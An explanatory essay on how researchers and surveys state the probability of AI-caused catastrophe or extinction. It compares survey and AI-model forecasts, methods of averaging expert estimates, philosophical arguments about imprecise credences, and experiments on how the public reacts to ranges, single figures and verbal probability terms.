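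Three days after Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project Harford mentions, in which AI models do the forecasting. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The median forecasts of four leading models put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Depending on the date chosen, one could truthfully report the AI forecast as below half a percent or above 10%. The models also differed from one another, with Opus 5 forecasting 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%.

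There is some reason to take the AI models' forecasts seriously. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He adds that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds of question, and forecasting the end of civilisation is very different from forecasting the next election. The models' forecasts also aren't independent of human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web and reads sources before answering, so the forecasts may partly repeat what human experts have published. The models also rerun the forecasts every week. Harford, writing some weeks after the launch, gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%.

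Finally, another "more than 10%" has almost nothing to do with Hubinger's. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, which two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in June 2026, collected judgements from 272 experts in 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But *Prioritizing risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or some comparable harm to society, so an expensive enough cyberattack would qualify even if it killed no one.

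| Respondents | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
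| Tournament specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2050; by 2100 | Median 2%; 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2050; by 2100 | Median 6%; 12.3% |
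| 272 experts, published June 2026 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm, from each of 18 risks | Five years | More than 10% |

Most of these rows can't be ranked against one another. The summit's 25% is five times LEAP's 5%, but humanity could lose power without a tenth of people dying, and the summit's figure includes catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI. Even where Kestin and Soares adapted a question from the AI Impacts survey, the results are only loosely comparable, partly because their Harvard audience answered more than two years after the researchers in that survey.

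Estimates of different outcomes can be compared when one outcome includes the other. If AI kills everyone by September 2036, it will also have killed more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Anyone who gives the first outcome more than a 10% chance, as Hubinger does, must give the second more than 10% too. LEAP's median expert forecast for the second was 2%, and the AI models' forecast was 6%. Hubinger's implied estimate is higher than both, and differences in wording can't explain the gap.

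Individual researchers' figures are often harder to place in a range. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Hubinger's lower bound and two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. His overall estimate could be much lower if he thinks regulation is likely. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes another lower bound, from the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, of "at least a 10% chance" of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high".

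### Three averages of the same five experts

Suppose five experts answer the same question and say 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 90%. Someone who wants a single figure has to choose an average.

The median, the middle answer, is 10%. The mean is (1 + 5 + 10 + 30 + 90) ÷ 5 = 27.2%. A third method, popular among forecasters, is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 10 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.111. The five odds are 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111, 0.429 and 9. Their product is about 0.000228, and its fifth root is 0.187. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.187 ÷ 1.187, or about 16%.

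So the same experts can support a headline of 10%, 16% or 27%. The surveys have this problem too. AI researchers' median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

The methods also react differently to extreme views. If the most optimistic expert changed her answer from 1% to 0.01%, the median would stay at 10% and the mean would fall only to 27.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 16% to 7%. If she answered 0%, the geometric mean would also be 0%, whatever the other four thought. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of zero.

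Which average makes sense depends on why the experts disagree. The mean suits a listener who thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds suits a listener who thinks people with extreme views have strong evidence for them. The median is the safest choice if some respondents may have misread the question or exaggerated. Whichever average is used, a public that hears only a single figure such as "27%" won't learn that one expert considers catastrophe unlikely and another thinks it nearly certain.

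### Whether a credence can be a range

A range given by one person is harder to interpret, because a single credence of 20% already expresses uncertainty. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that a rational person's credences should be sharp, meaning each is a single number. His argument uses a pair of bets, which can be adapted to a range of 10% to 50%.

Suppose the bets are on whether a certain start-up will fail this year, since nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction. The researcher knows in advance that someone will offer her bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B.

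| | If the start-up fails | If it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | She loses £13 | She wins £7 |
| Bet B | She wins £15 | She loses £5 |

If she takes both, she makes £2 whatever happens. With a sharp credence she will always want at least one of them, because A is favourable if the chance of failure is below 35% and B is favourable if it is above 25%. But if her credence is the range from 10% to 50%, A looks good at 10% and bad at 50%, and B the other way round. A natural rule for imprecise credences lets her refuse any bet that looks bad somewhere in her range, so she could refuse both and turn down a certain £2, which Elga thought no rational person would do.

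She could avoid this by judging the bets together, since taking both is better than taking neither at every point in her range. Elga objected that this would make her decision about B depend on what she had done about A. Once she has refused A, her choice about B is the same as if nobody had offered her A.

The philosopher James M. Joyce defended imprecise credences in the same year, arguing that sharp ones commit people to much more than their evidence supports. If a coin could be biased to any degree, and a woman treats every degree of bias as equally likely, her credence in heads is 50%. Her assumption also implies that every total from 0 to 100 heads is equally likely in 100 tosses, so she must put the probability of fewer than ten heads at 10 ÷ 101, or just under 10%. She has no evidence for anything so specific. Joyce would describe her state of mind with a whole set of credences, like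 a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion, and she would firmly believe only what all of them accept.

Joyce is right that a single figure can look better supported than it is. But someone who holds a range still needs a way to turn it into a decision, and Elga's bets show what can go wrong without one. Someone who prefers sharp credences can also admit that her evidence is thin, by saying 20% and adding that it wouldn't take much to change her mind.

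### When the width of a range matters

Resilience is how little someone should expect her credence to move if new evidence arrives. A 50% credence that a fair coin will land heads is very resilient because it stays at 50% even after ten heads in a row. For Joyce's coin, the woman's credence should rise from 50% to 67% after a single head.

This gives one person's range a workable meaning. The researcher could mean that, after another year of study, she expects her credence to be somewhere between 10% and 50%. Her present 20% then has to be the average of where she might end up, because if she expected to move upwards on average, she should move now. If the two ends were the only possibilities, 10% would have to be three times as likely as 50%:

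(0.75 × 10) + (0.25 × 50) = 20%.

Some choices depend only on that average. Suppose a minister must decide today, once and for all, whether to pause AI development. A catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a pause would prevent it but do 15 units of harm itself. Without a pause, the expected harm is 20 units if the risk is definitely 20%. It is also 20 if there is a three-in-four chance that the risk is 10% and a one-in-four chance that it is 50%. The minister should pause in both cases, because 20 is more than 15.

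It does make a difference if she can learn something first. Say that a year of research would show whether the risk is 10% or 50%. If it turns out to be 10%, she lets development continue and accepts an expected harm of 10. If it is 50%, she pauses, at a cost of 15. On average this comes to

(0.75 × 10) + (0.25 × 15) = 11.25,

which is better than the 15 from pausing immediately. If going unprotected for the year adds 1 unit of expected harm, the total is 12.25, and waiting is still worthwhile. But if her 20% is so resilient that no research will shift it, she will only end up pausing a year late, at a total cost of 16.

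The argument for waiting depends on how dangerous the year is. If it added more than 3.75 units of expected harm, she should pause at once, however unsettled her credence. She might also be able to pause now and lift the pause if the news is good. Suppose the first year of the pause accounts for 1 of its 15 units. Then the average cost is

(0.25 × 15) + (0.75 × 11) = 12,

slightly less than waiting, and nobody is exposed to the danger while the research goes on. An unsettled estimate is thus a reason to pay for research and to prefer measures that a government can reverse. It isn't automatically a reason for delay.

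### The range that left out most specialists

A range can mislead as badly as a lower bound if its upper end is too low. In 2017, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated the risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence in the next 100 years at "between 1% and 10%". Bensinger criticised this estimate in his comments on Carlsmith's report.

Bensinger believed that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would have put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. If so, 80,000 Hours had given its readers a range that excluded most specialists' views, without telling them. Bensinger accepted that AI is hard to forecast, but argued that "uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism" and thought it should have made the range wider rather than kept it below 10%.

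Bensinger saw the range as part of a habit of choosing figures that are easy to defend. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This estimate is unusually careful because it includes how robust each bound is. But it has no upper figure, and Bensinger complained that readers come away anchored to the lowest number without knowing what the author expects. Each writer may have a sensible reason for choosing a defensible figure, but if they all do it, the public gets a lopsided picture.

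Another researcher doubted the claim about the 80% and offered to bet against it, so Bensinger ran a survey. One commenter summed up the typical answer as about 30%, somewhat lower than Bensinger had expected but well above the top of 80,000 Hours' range. Bensinger's question had no deadline, which would make the specialists' figures higher, while 80,000 Hours had included catastrophes that were merely severe, which should have raised its range.

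Other commenters pointed out that 80,000 Hours might have had good grounds for a lower estimate, since people worried about AI are more likely to become safety researchers. Carlsmith had consulted specialists himself and got a different impression of their views. He also thought that raising an estimate to be cautious distorts a writer's best guess just as much as lowering it to avoid sounding alarmist.

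These are reasons for 80,000 Hours to disagree with the specialists. Bensinger accepted that it might, but he wanted it to say so. A reader who sees "between 1% and 10%" will naturally assume that informed people's estimates fall within that range. The charity could have corrected that impression without changing either number by adding one sentence to say that many specialists would go higher and explain why it didn't follow them.

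## How audiences react to ranges, single figures and words

Experts mostly do not lose public trust when they admit uncertainty about a number, according to psychologists' experiments with more than 40,000 people on figures about unemployment, disease and sport. Many experts expect to lose trust, so they leave uncertainty out of their public statements. Before these experiments, the US National Academies had taken the same view, writing in a report on science communication that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty". Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on the probability of human extinction, so anyone choosing how to state that figure has to judge how far the results carry over.

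### Ranges and trust

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, showed people short texts in the style of a news report. In their first experiment, 1,122 participants read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another group also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure and a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and it could be somewhat higher or lower.

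Trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale for the bare figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The gap between the first two was small enough to be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the figures fell slightly with the sentence and did not fall with the range.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, which had 4,249 participants, and found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The larger difference means that the typical person who saw only the figure trusted it more than about 70% of those who also read the sentence did. The range had practically no effect on trust in the source.

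One of these experiments is especially relevant to AI risk because it tested a very wide range with and without a best guess. Participants read that unemployment had fallen "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", or only that it had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000". The first version did not significantly reduce trust in the number, although the top of the range was more than twelve times the bottom. The second reduced trust by about a third of a standard deviation. A third version, "116,000 (±99,000)", reduced it by about the same amount, although it contains the same information as the first. The plus-or-minus form did no significant harm in a later experiment, so I wouldn't rely much on that result, but the comparison between the first two versions suggests that people are more comfortable with a range when it comes with a best guess.

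The range got a similar reaction outside the laboratory. In October 2019, readers of a live BBC News article saw one of three versions of a sentence about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who read that the rate was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist no less.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Some also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)", which resembles a researcher's estimate of 20% with a range from 10% to 50%. Adding the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale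 and had no significant effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence slightly lowered both.

A second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, compared figures for the past week with forecasts for the next one. People who read that daily deaths would average about 591, with a range from 371 to 1,081, trusted the forecast as much as people who saw only the average. But Kerr and colleagues mention another study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID deaths as a range said they trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number did.

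These results may not apply to AI, for two reasons. Readers can attribute a wide range in hospital data to too few patients so far, but a range for extinction risk comes from somebody's judgement, and more counting won't narrow it. The BBC's readers also trusted the statisticians beforehand, rating them 5.3 out of 7 on average, while many readers of Hubinger's post suspected marketing. An experiment in which a range preserved existing trust can't show whether a range would create any.

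### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, distinguishes between advisers who sound unsure and advisers who confidently give advice that includes uncertainty. It reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of them, people received advice before predicting the results of basketball or baseball games, and earned more if they were right.

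Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes how participants judged advisers who worded sports predictions differently. Participants thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure, but". They didn't think less of advisers who gave ranges, such as a prediction that two teams would score between 197 and 217 points. They rated "a 57% chance" that the Chicago Cubs would win above a flat prediction of a win, but they rated "probably" below the flat prediction.

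In a forced choice, more than four in five participants chose an adviser who gave an approximate percentage over one who made a flat prediction. In the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a man who makes population projections for local councils quotes these results at length. He had assumed the opposite, because the planners he works with usually ask for a single number.

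Gaertig and Simmons count a single probability, such as "a 57% chance that the Cubs will win", as uncertain advice, and people seem to like advice in this form. The nearest equivalent for AI risk is "a 20% chance of catastrophe". The ranges they tested were of points scored, so their results can't show how people react to a range of probabilities. They also found that people's preference for a percentage over a flat prediction was stronger when the percentage was higher, so it may be weaker for extinction risk, where most published estimates are below 50%.

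The reaction to "I am not sure" gives some support to Soares's view that hesitant speakers are less persuasive. It also suggests that a researcher can avoid the problem by firmly stating a range, such as "I think it's between 10% and 50%." She can be firm because she can be confident that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested whether people follow advice more when it comes with a range. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made a prediction and then saw a best guess from an adviser or a statistical model. Half or more of them, depending on the study, also saw a range around that guess. In most studies, they then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the best guess for a bonus. People followed the advice more when it came with a range in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically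 significant in seven. The gain was usually about three percentage points.

In one of these studies, run in July 2020, participants estimated how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. They then saw a model's forecast, such as 146,000, and could revise their estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the forecast) to 1 (adopting it), people who saw only a single figure gave it a weight of 0.48. Those who were also told there was a 95% chance that the total would be between 140,000 and 158,000 gave it a weight of 0.52.

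That range covers 18,000 deaths, about an eighth of the best guess, while a range from 10% to 50% covers 40 percentage points, twice a best guess of 20%. Gaertig and Simmons recommend "reasonably-sized" ranges and calculated theirs from past data, betting odds or published models. Their results are good evidence that a range needn't make advice less persuasive, but weaker evidence about a range as wide as 10% to 50% that rests on personal judgment.

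A study of climate predictions compares one-sided and two-sided statements more directly. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, an account by a researcher, describes how Americans reacted to scientists' predictions about rising sea levels. Adding both a best and a worst case to the prediction increased trust in the scientists, while adding only the worst case did not. When the scientists also said that nobody could quantify the full effects, because storm surges are unpredictable, trust returned to about the same level as for a single prediction. Anyone who talks honestly about AI could lose the benefit of a range in the same way, because some of the risk is very hard to quantify.

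Reactions also depend on the listener. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that people who tend to think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is fairly certain. A range may therefore be received better in a briefing for specialists in another field than in a short television interview, though nobody has tested this comparison for AI risk.

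### Forecasts that give a range of probabilities

The experiments closest to the AI case used mock intelligence reports. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) describes three studies in which participants read narrative evidence and a probability for an event, given as either a single number or a range. As with AI risk, nobody could have calculated these probabilities by counting past cases.

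After learning what had happened, participants tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the forecast had been a range. In one study, they also thought a range was more useful for making a decision when the probability was high, and a single figure more useful when it was low. Dieckmann and colleagues concluded that ranges may have distinct advantages for decision-makers.

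The benefit in hindsight can matter only if AI doesn't kill everyone. If it doesn't, a researcher who said "between 10% and 50%" may keep more of her reputation than one who said 50%, which could help with later warnings. The finding about low probabilities is a point in favour of single figures, since many estimates of AI risk are low compared with ordinary forecasts, even if they are terrifying for an event of this kind.

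Listeners' reactions may also depend on what sort of uncertainty they think is involved. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) predicted that experts who give a single figure would seem more credible about things that somebody could in principle know, such as the height of a mountain. AI risk depends partly on facts of this kind, about how AI systems work, and partly on unpredictable decisions by companies and governments. If Rude is right, people who see AI risk mainly as a technical question may wonder why the expert hasn't worked out the answer.

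### What readers see inside a range

Readers who trust a range still have to decide which values in it are most likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory studied this in three experiments in *At Home on the Range?* (2015). The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises the method. Participants saw a range and chose whether all its values were equally likely, the middle was more likely, or the ends were more likely. Without further clues, they split fairly evenly between the first two options, and a few chose the ends.

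People interpreted ranges in much the same way whether the range described a quantity such as temperature or the probability of an event. This is one of the better reasons to think that research on ordinary quantities applies to AI risk.

If a researcher whose best guess is 20% says only "between 10% and 50%", a reader who thinks every value in the range is equally likely will expect (10 + 50) ÷ 2 = 30%. Readers who think the values cluster around the middle, or that the two ends are equally likely and the middle is rare, will also expect 30%. All of them arrive at a figure 1.5 times her best guess.

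Dieckmann and colleagues found that adding a best estimate made people more likely to think values near the middle were the most probable, and that a simple graph made their interpretations more alike. A graph of a lopsided range like the researcher's would also have to show which way it leans. Skill with numbers has a less consistent effect. More numerate people were more likely to favour the middle in these experiments, but *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that highly numerate participants were more prone to treat all values as about equally likely.

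Other readers seem to fix on one end. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* describes work by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which people thought the most reliable figure in a range for a health or environmental risk was its upper limit. A range also made the risk seem greater than a single estimate did. In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, a study of climate projections, readers' best estimates instead fell below the average of two experts' forecasts, and fell further below it when the experts contradicted each other than when both were merely imprecise.

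The anchoring experiments gave some reason to expect that people would give more weight to the low number in a range because they hear it first. Johnson and Slovic's result suggests that they may give more weight to the high number when the hazard is frightening. I suspect it depends on whom the listener distrusts. Given a range of 10% to 50%, someone who thinks AI companies conceal dangers will believe the 50%, and someone who thinks they exaggerate to impress investors will believe the 10%.

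### Words with and without numbers

A speaker could avoid these problems by using words such as "unlikely" or "a serious possibility". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, officially defines some of these words as probabilities. "Likely" means above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The categories overlap, so a reader may not know whether "likely" means 66% to 90% or 66% to 100%.

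The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed members of the public in 24 countries sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. People took the probability terms in these sentences to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When numbers appeared beside the terms, people interpreted them more as intended and distinguished them better from one another.

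US intelligence agencies use a similar vocabulary with different limits, and readers misunderstand it too. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested it on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities*. With the words alone, participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. When the sentence included the numbers in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the match rose to 66%, which still left about a third of interpretations wrong. Putting the numbers in a table that readers could open with a click brought no comparable improvement.

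These experiments apply fairly directly to AI risk, since the words express probabilities of events. They also expose a problem specific to catastrophes. By the IPCC's definitions, "unlikely" describes both a 20% and a 1% chance of extinction. A researcher who puts the chance at 20% regards the situation as an emergency, but the word sounds reassuring. Ordinary phrases such as "a real risk" sound alarming, but a listener can't tell whether they mean 2% or 60%.

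*Making sense of uncertainty* reports that people grasped the general idea of uncertainty more easily when it came with a label such as "high" or "low", but did better with numerical ranges for questions about a specific outcome. Some people gave the labels so much weight that their choices conflicted with their own values.

In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, saying that a figure was uncertain without saying by how much reduced trust more than any range did. That counts against a common way of softening a number, in which the speaker says "20%" and adds only that it could be higher or lower.

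### Objections to ranges

A range as wide as "10% to 50%" can sound like an admission of ignorance, and some people take ignorance as a reason not to worry. In a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Scott Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because nobody can predict what AI will do, everything will be fine. He gave the example of an enormous alien starship heading for Earth. Few people would conclude that it was harmless just because they had no idea what it would do.

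A more careful version of the argument is that most technologies haven't come close to wiping out humanity, so without strong evidence the probability should stay very low. Alexander replied that there is no record of earlier superintelligences to calculate a rate from, just as there is none for alien starships. I think this answers the claim that ignorance by itself implies safety, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Someone who thinks AI resembles earlier technologies can still defend a low figure, though his argument then rests on a comparison that others can examine rather than on ignorance.

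A wider range can also justify more concern. If a researcher becomes less sure and widens her range from "10% to 50%" to "1% to 90%", a listener who treats every value as equally likely should raise his estimate from 30% to 45.5%. He has no reason to lower it unless he thinks the truth lies near the bottom. No experiment described here has tested whether people interpret a very wide range this way, and it would be unwise to assume that they do.

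Some people also take a range as evidence that the experts are incompetent or dishonest. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes several studies of how people react to ranges for environmental health risks. In one, about a third of participants thought the range made the government seem less competent, and around 40% didn't think the government was telling the truth. A later reanalysis found that between 25% and 49% of participants saw honesty and competence in the ranges, while between 8% and 20% saw the opposite. The suspicious minority could well be larger when the range comes from an AI company, whose employees have an obvious interest in the subject.

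People may also take whichever end of a range suits them. Given a range of 10% to 50%, a lobbyist against regulation can say that even the pessimists admit the risk may be only 10%, and a campaigner can say that Anthropic's own staff put it as high as 50%. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in two studies that people's motives and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they considered likely. Being good with numbers didn't remove the effect. Making the correct interpretation clear weakened it, and according to the food safety guidance, a graph almost eliminated it in one case.

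van der Bles and colleagues found something that appears to conflict with this. In their experiment on migration figures, people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration reacted to a range in the same way. But that experiment measured how much people trusted the number, whereas Dieckmann and colleagues asked where in the range they thought the truth lay. Two readers can trust a range equally and still each favour the end they like.

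How much this should worry a speaker depends on what she would say instead of a range. If she would say "more than 10%", the lobbyist could already quote the 10%, so a range gives him nothing new. If she would say "about 20%", a range does give him a lower number to quote, which is a real drawback. It also gives the campaigner a higher one, but a speaker who expects her opponents to be heard more widely may reasonably prefer the single figure.

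The most serious objection to giving a range is that it can hide what the speaker thinks. Someone who believes 12% and someone who believes 48% can both say "between 10% and 50%", and each may do so to avoid an argument. The experiments suggest that listeners then have to guess where the speaker leans and may trust the range less. The speaker can avoid this by saying "about 20%, though I could see it being anywhere from 10% to 50%". If she has no best guess, the range alone is an accurate report of her view, and she could add that she has none.

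### Whether messages about extinction mobilise people

All this assumes that talking to the public about extinction is worthwhile. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such messages rarely move people to act, however well worded, because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Stories about jobs and children, by contrast, concern things people already worry about.

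Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction came last overall and did poorly in every demographic group, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

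Participants had to choose between messages, so the results show only how the messages compare with each other. One theme would have come last even if every message would have persuaded many people to sign a petition. The survey also measured what people found compelling on a screen and didn't track what they did afterwards.

The study by Trippenbach and colleagues has little bearing on how to word a risk estimate. They compared themes and persuasive tactics, such as telling a story or appealing to a consensus, but didn't compare "more than 10%" with "20%" or "between 10% and 50%". A campaigner could accept that jobs are a better subject for a campaign and still need to know how to answer a journalist who asks for her p(doom).

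Part of the argument, that the public can't engage with the subject of AI extinction, is also hard to maintain now. Trippenbach and colleagues pointed out that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass mobilisation and very few internet searches for "AI extinction". Less than a year after their survey, Coxon's thread about extinction drew a very large audience, and politicians responded within days. This one episode doesn't refute the survey, since attention isn't the same as lasting political support, and an insider's resignation is more dramatic than a test message.

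Mobilising people is also a different aim from informing them. If an honest statement of the risk persuaded fewer people than a story about lost jobs, a campaign would have a reason to talk about jobs, but that wouldn't justify a researcher in misreporting her credence.

### The forms compared

The table uses the example of the researcher whose best guess is 20% and who could defend anything from 10% to 50%. It lists a range with a best guess separately from a range alone because people reacted to the two differently.

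| Form | What it conveys | What it loses | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound: "more than 10%" | A minimum that people with very different estimates can share | Her best guess and any upper limit | For countable quantities, people usually guess a figure close to the bound. In the sea-level study, a one-sided limit didn't increase trust, but it was a worst case |
| Point estimate: "about 20%" | Where she comes down | How easily she might move | In sports predictions, people preferred a percentage to a flat prediction. In one study of mock intelligence forecasts, they found single figures more useful at low probabilities |
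| Range: "between 10% and 50%" | How unsettled she is, and that the risk could be high | Which way she leans | Readers disagree about which values are likely. Without a best guess, a range lowered trust in an unemployment figure by about a third of a standard deviation |
| Range with best guess: "about 20%, perhaps 10% to 50%" | Her estimate and how unsettled it is | Brevity, and a journalist may cut half of it | Little or no loss of trust for statistics. Gaertig and Simmons found that people followed such advice slightly more often, though with narrower ranges |
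| Words: "unlikely", "a real risk" | A general impression, and sometimes a sense of urgency | The size of the risk | Without numbers, readers matched the official meaning 32% of the time, according to Wintle and colleagues, and with numbers in the sentence 66% |

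## How to tell non-specialists what you believe

A speaker has to decide which outcome her number refers to before she chooses between a bound, a best guess and a range. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 90% chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI and a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. When a journalist asks for their p(doom), the one who counts loss of control as doom says 90% and the one who counts only extinction says 5%, so readers will think they disagree enormously even though their forecasts are the same.

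Gowers avoids ambiguity by telling readers near the start of his essay that "x-risk", short for existential risk, will mean only extinction caused by AI. A speaker with thirty seconds can replace "doom" with what she means, such as "AI kills everyone".

She should also give a date, such as "by the end of 2036", because "within the next decade" refers to a different period each year that people repeat it. A date would also have made it harder for Shendruk to turn Hubinger's ten years into 2030. Writers on health have a similar rule. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design material to help patients choose treatments, objects to "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify whom the 10% refers to. A better version, "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes", gives both the people and the period.

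It is harder to settle what the number assumes about other people's decisions. Imagine a researcher who puts the risk at 40% if companies carry on as they are, and at 5% if governments agree a strict treaty. She is 80% confident that they will agree one, so her overall credence is

(0.80 × 5) + (0.20 × 40) = 12%.

A minister who hears only "12%" may decide that the danger is too small to justify a treaty, even though the researcher gave such a low figure only because they expect a treaty.

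Very high figures can depend on politics too. A writer in *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts the risk at about 80% and says most of the remaining 20% comes from the possibility that the US government will stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely.

The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends separating the overall risk from the risk if companies build superintelligence soon with present techniques. One commenter objected that companies will have different techniques by the time they build it, and that people will quote the conditional figure as if it were the overall one. A speaker can make that mistake less likely by giving both figures: "12% overall, because I expect a treaty, but 40% without one."

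### Whether to quote p(doom) at all

Some people who are very worried about AI dislike exchanging p(doom) figures. Yudkowsky, whose objections the forum post reproduces, complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and they then started trading p(doom) instead. He says the number works socially like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather hear the probability of doom given a particular course of action. He points out that people with the same number may expect very different things to happen, and that most have never practised giving probabilities and checking how often they were right. He also thinks that forcing a vague intuition into a number can distort it.

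Instead of asking people for their p(doom), Yudkowsky suggests asking for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction. Their answers would tell the public what they want done, which p(doom) doesn't. But commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or nothing. Another commenter defended the question by comparing it to asking what it would take to fix a door, which nobody answers with a probability. The comparison is fair when people already agree the door is broken, but a member of the public who hears a researcher call for a worldwide ban will want to know how likely she thinks disaster is without one.

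Isaac King, who wants people to take the danger seriously, argues that explicit probabilities such as p(doom) seem strange to most people, and that when a speaker attaches one to a strange claim, they reject both. Campaigners persuaded the world to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without centring their case on personal probabilities. With a general audience, King would say "It's risky" or "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." A commenter objected that this invites people to reply that every technology is risky, and that he could see no way to answer them without probabilities.

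The events of September give King some support. Coxon's thread used the same phrase about gambling, gave no percentage and drew over 110 million views on X. But Axios reports that the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger, who did give a number, backed it. He was also a senior employee still working at Anthropic, so it's impossible to tell how much the number contributed.

Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*, defends asking for the figure. He concedes that if nearly everyone fell between 10% and 90%, arguing over whether 30% or 70% was right would be a waste of time. But over a third of his guests either dispute the use of probabilities or give a figure like 0.1%. He recalls that a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark said above 90% and Ball said below 0.1%. *In partial defence of p(doom)* adds that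 a number naturally prompts the question "why?", although it is of little use between people who already know the arguments.

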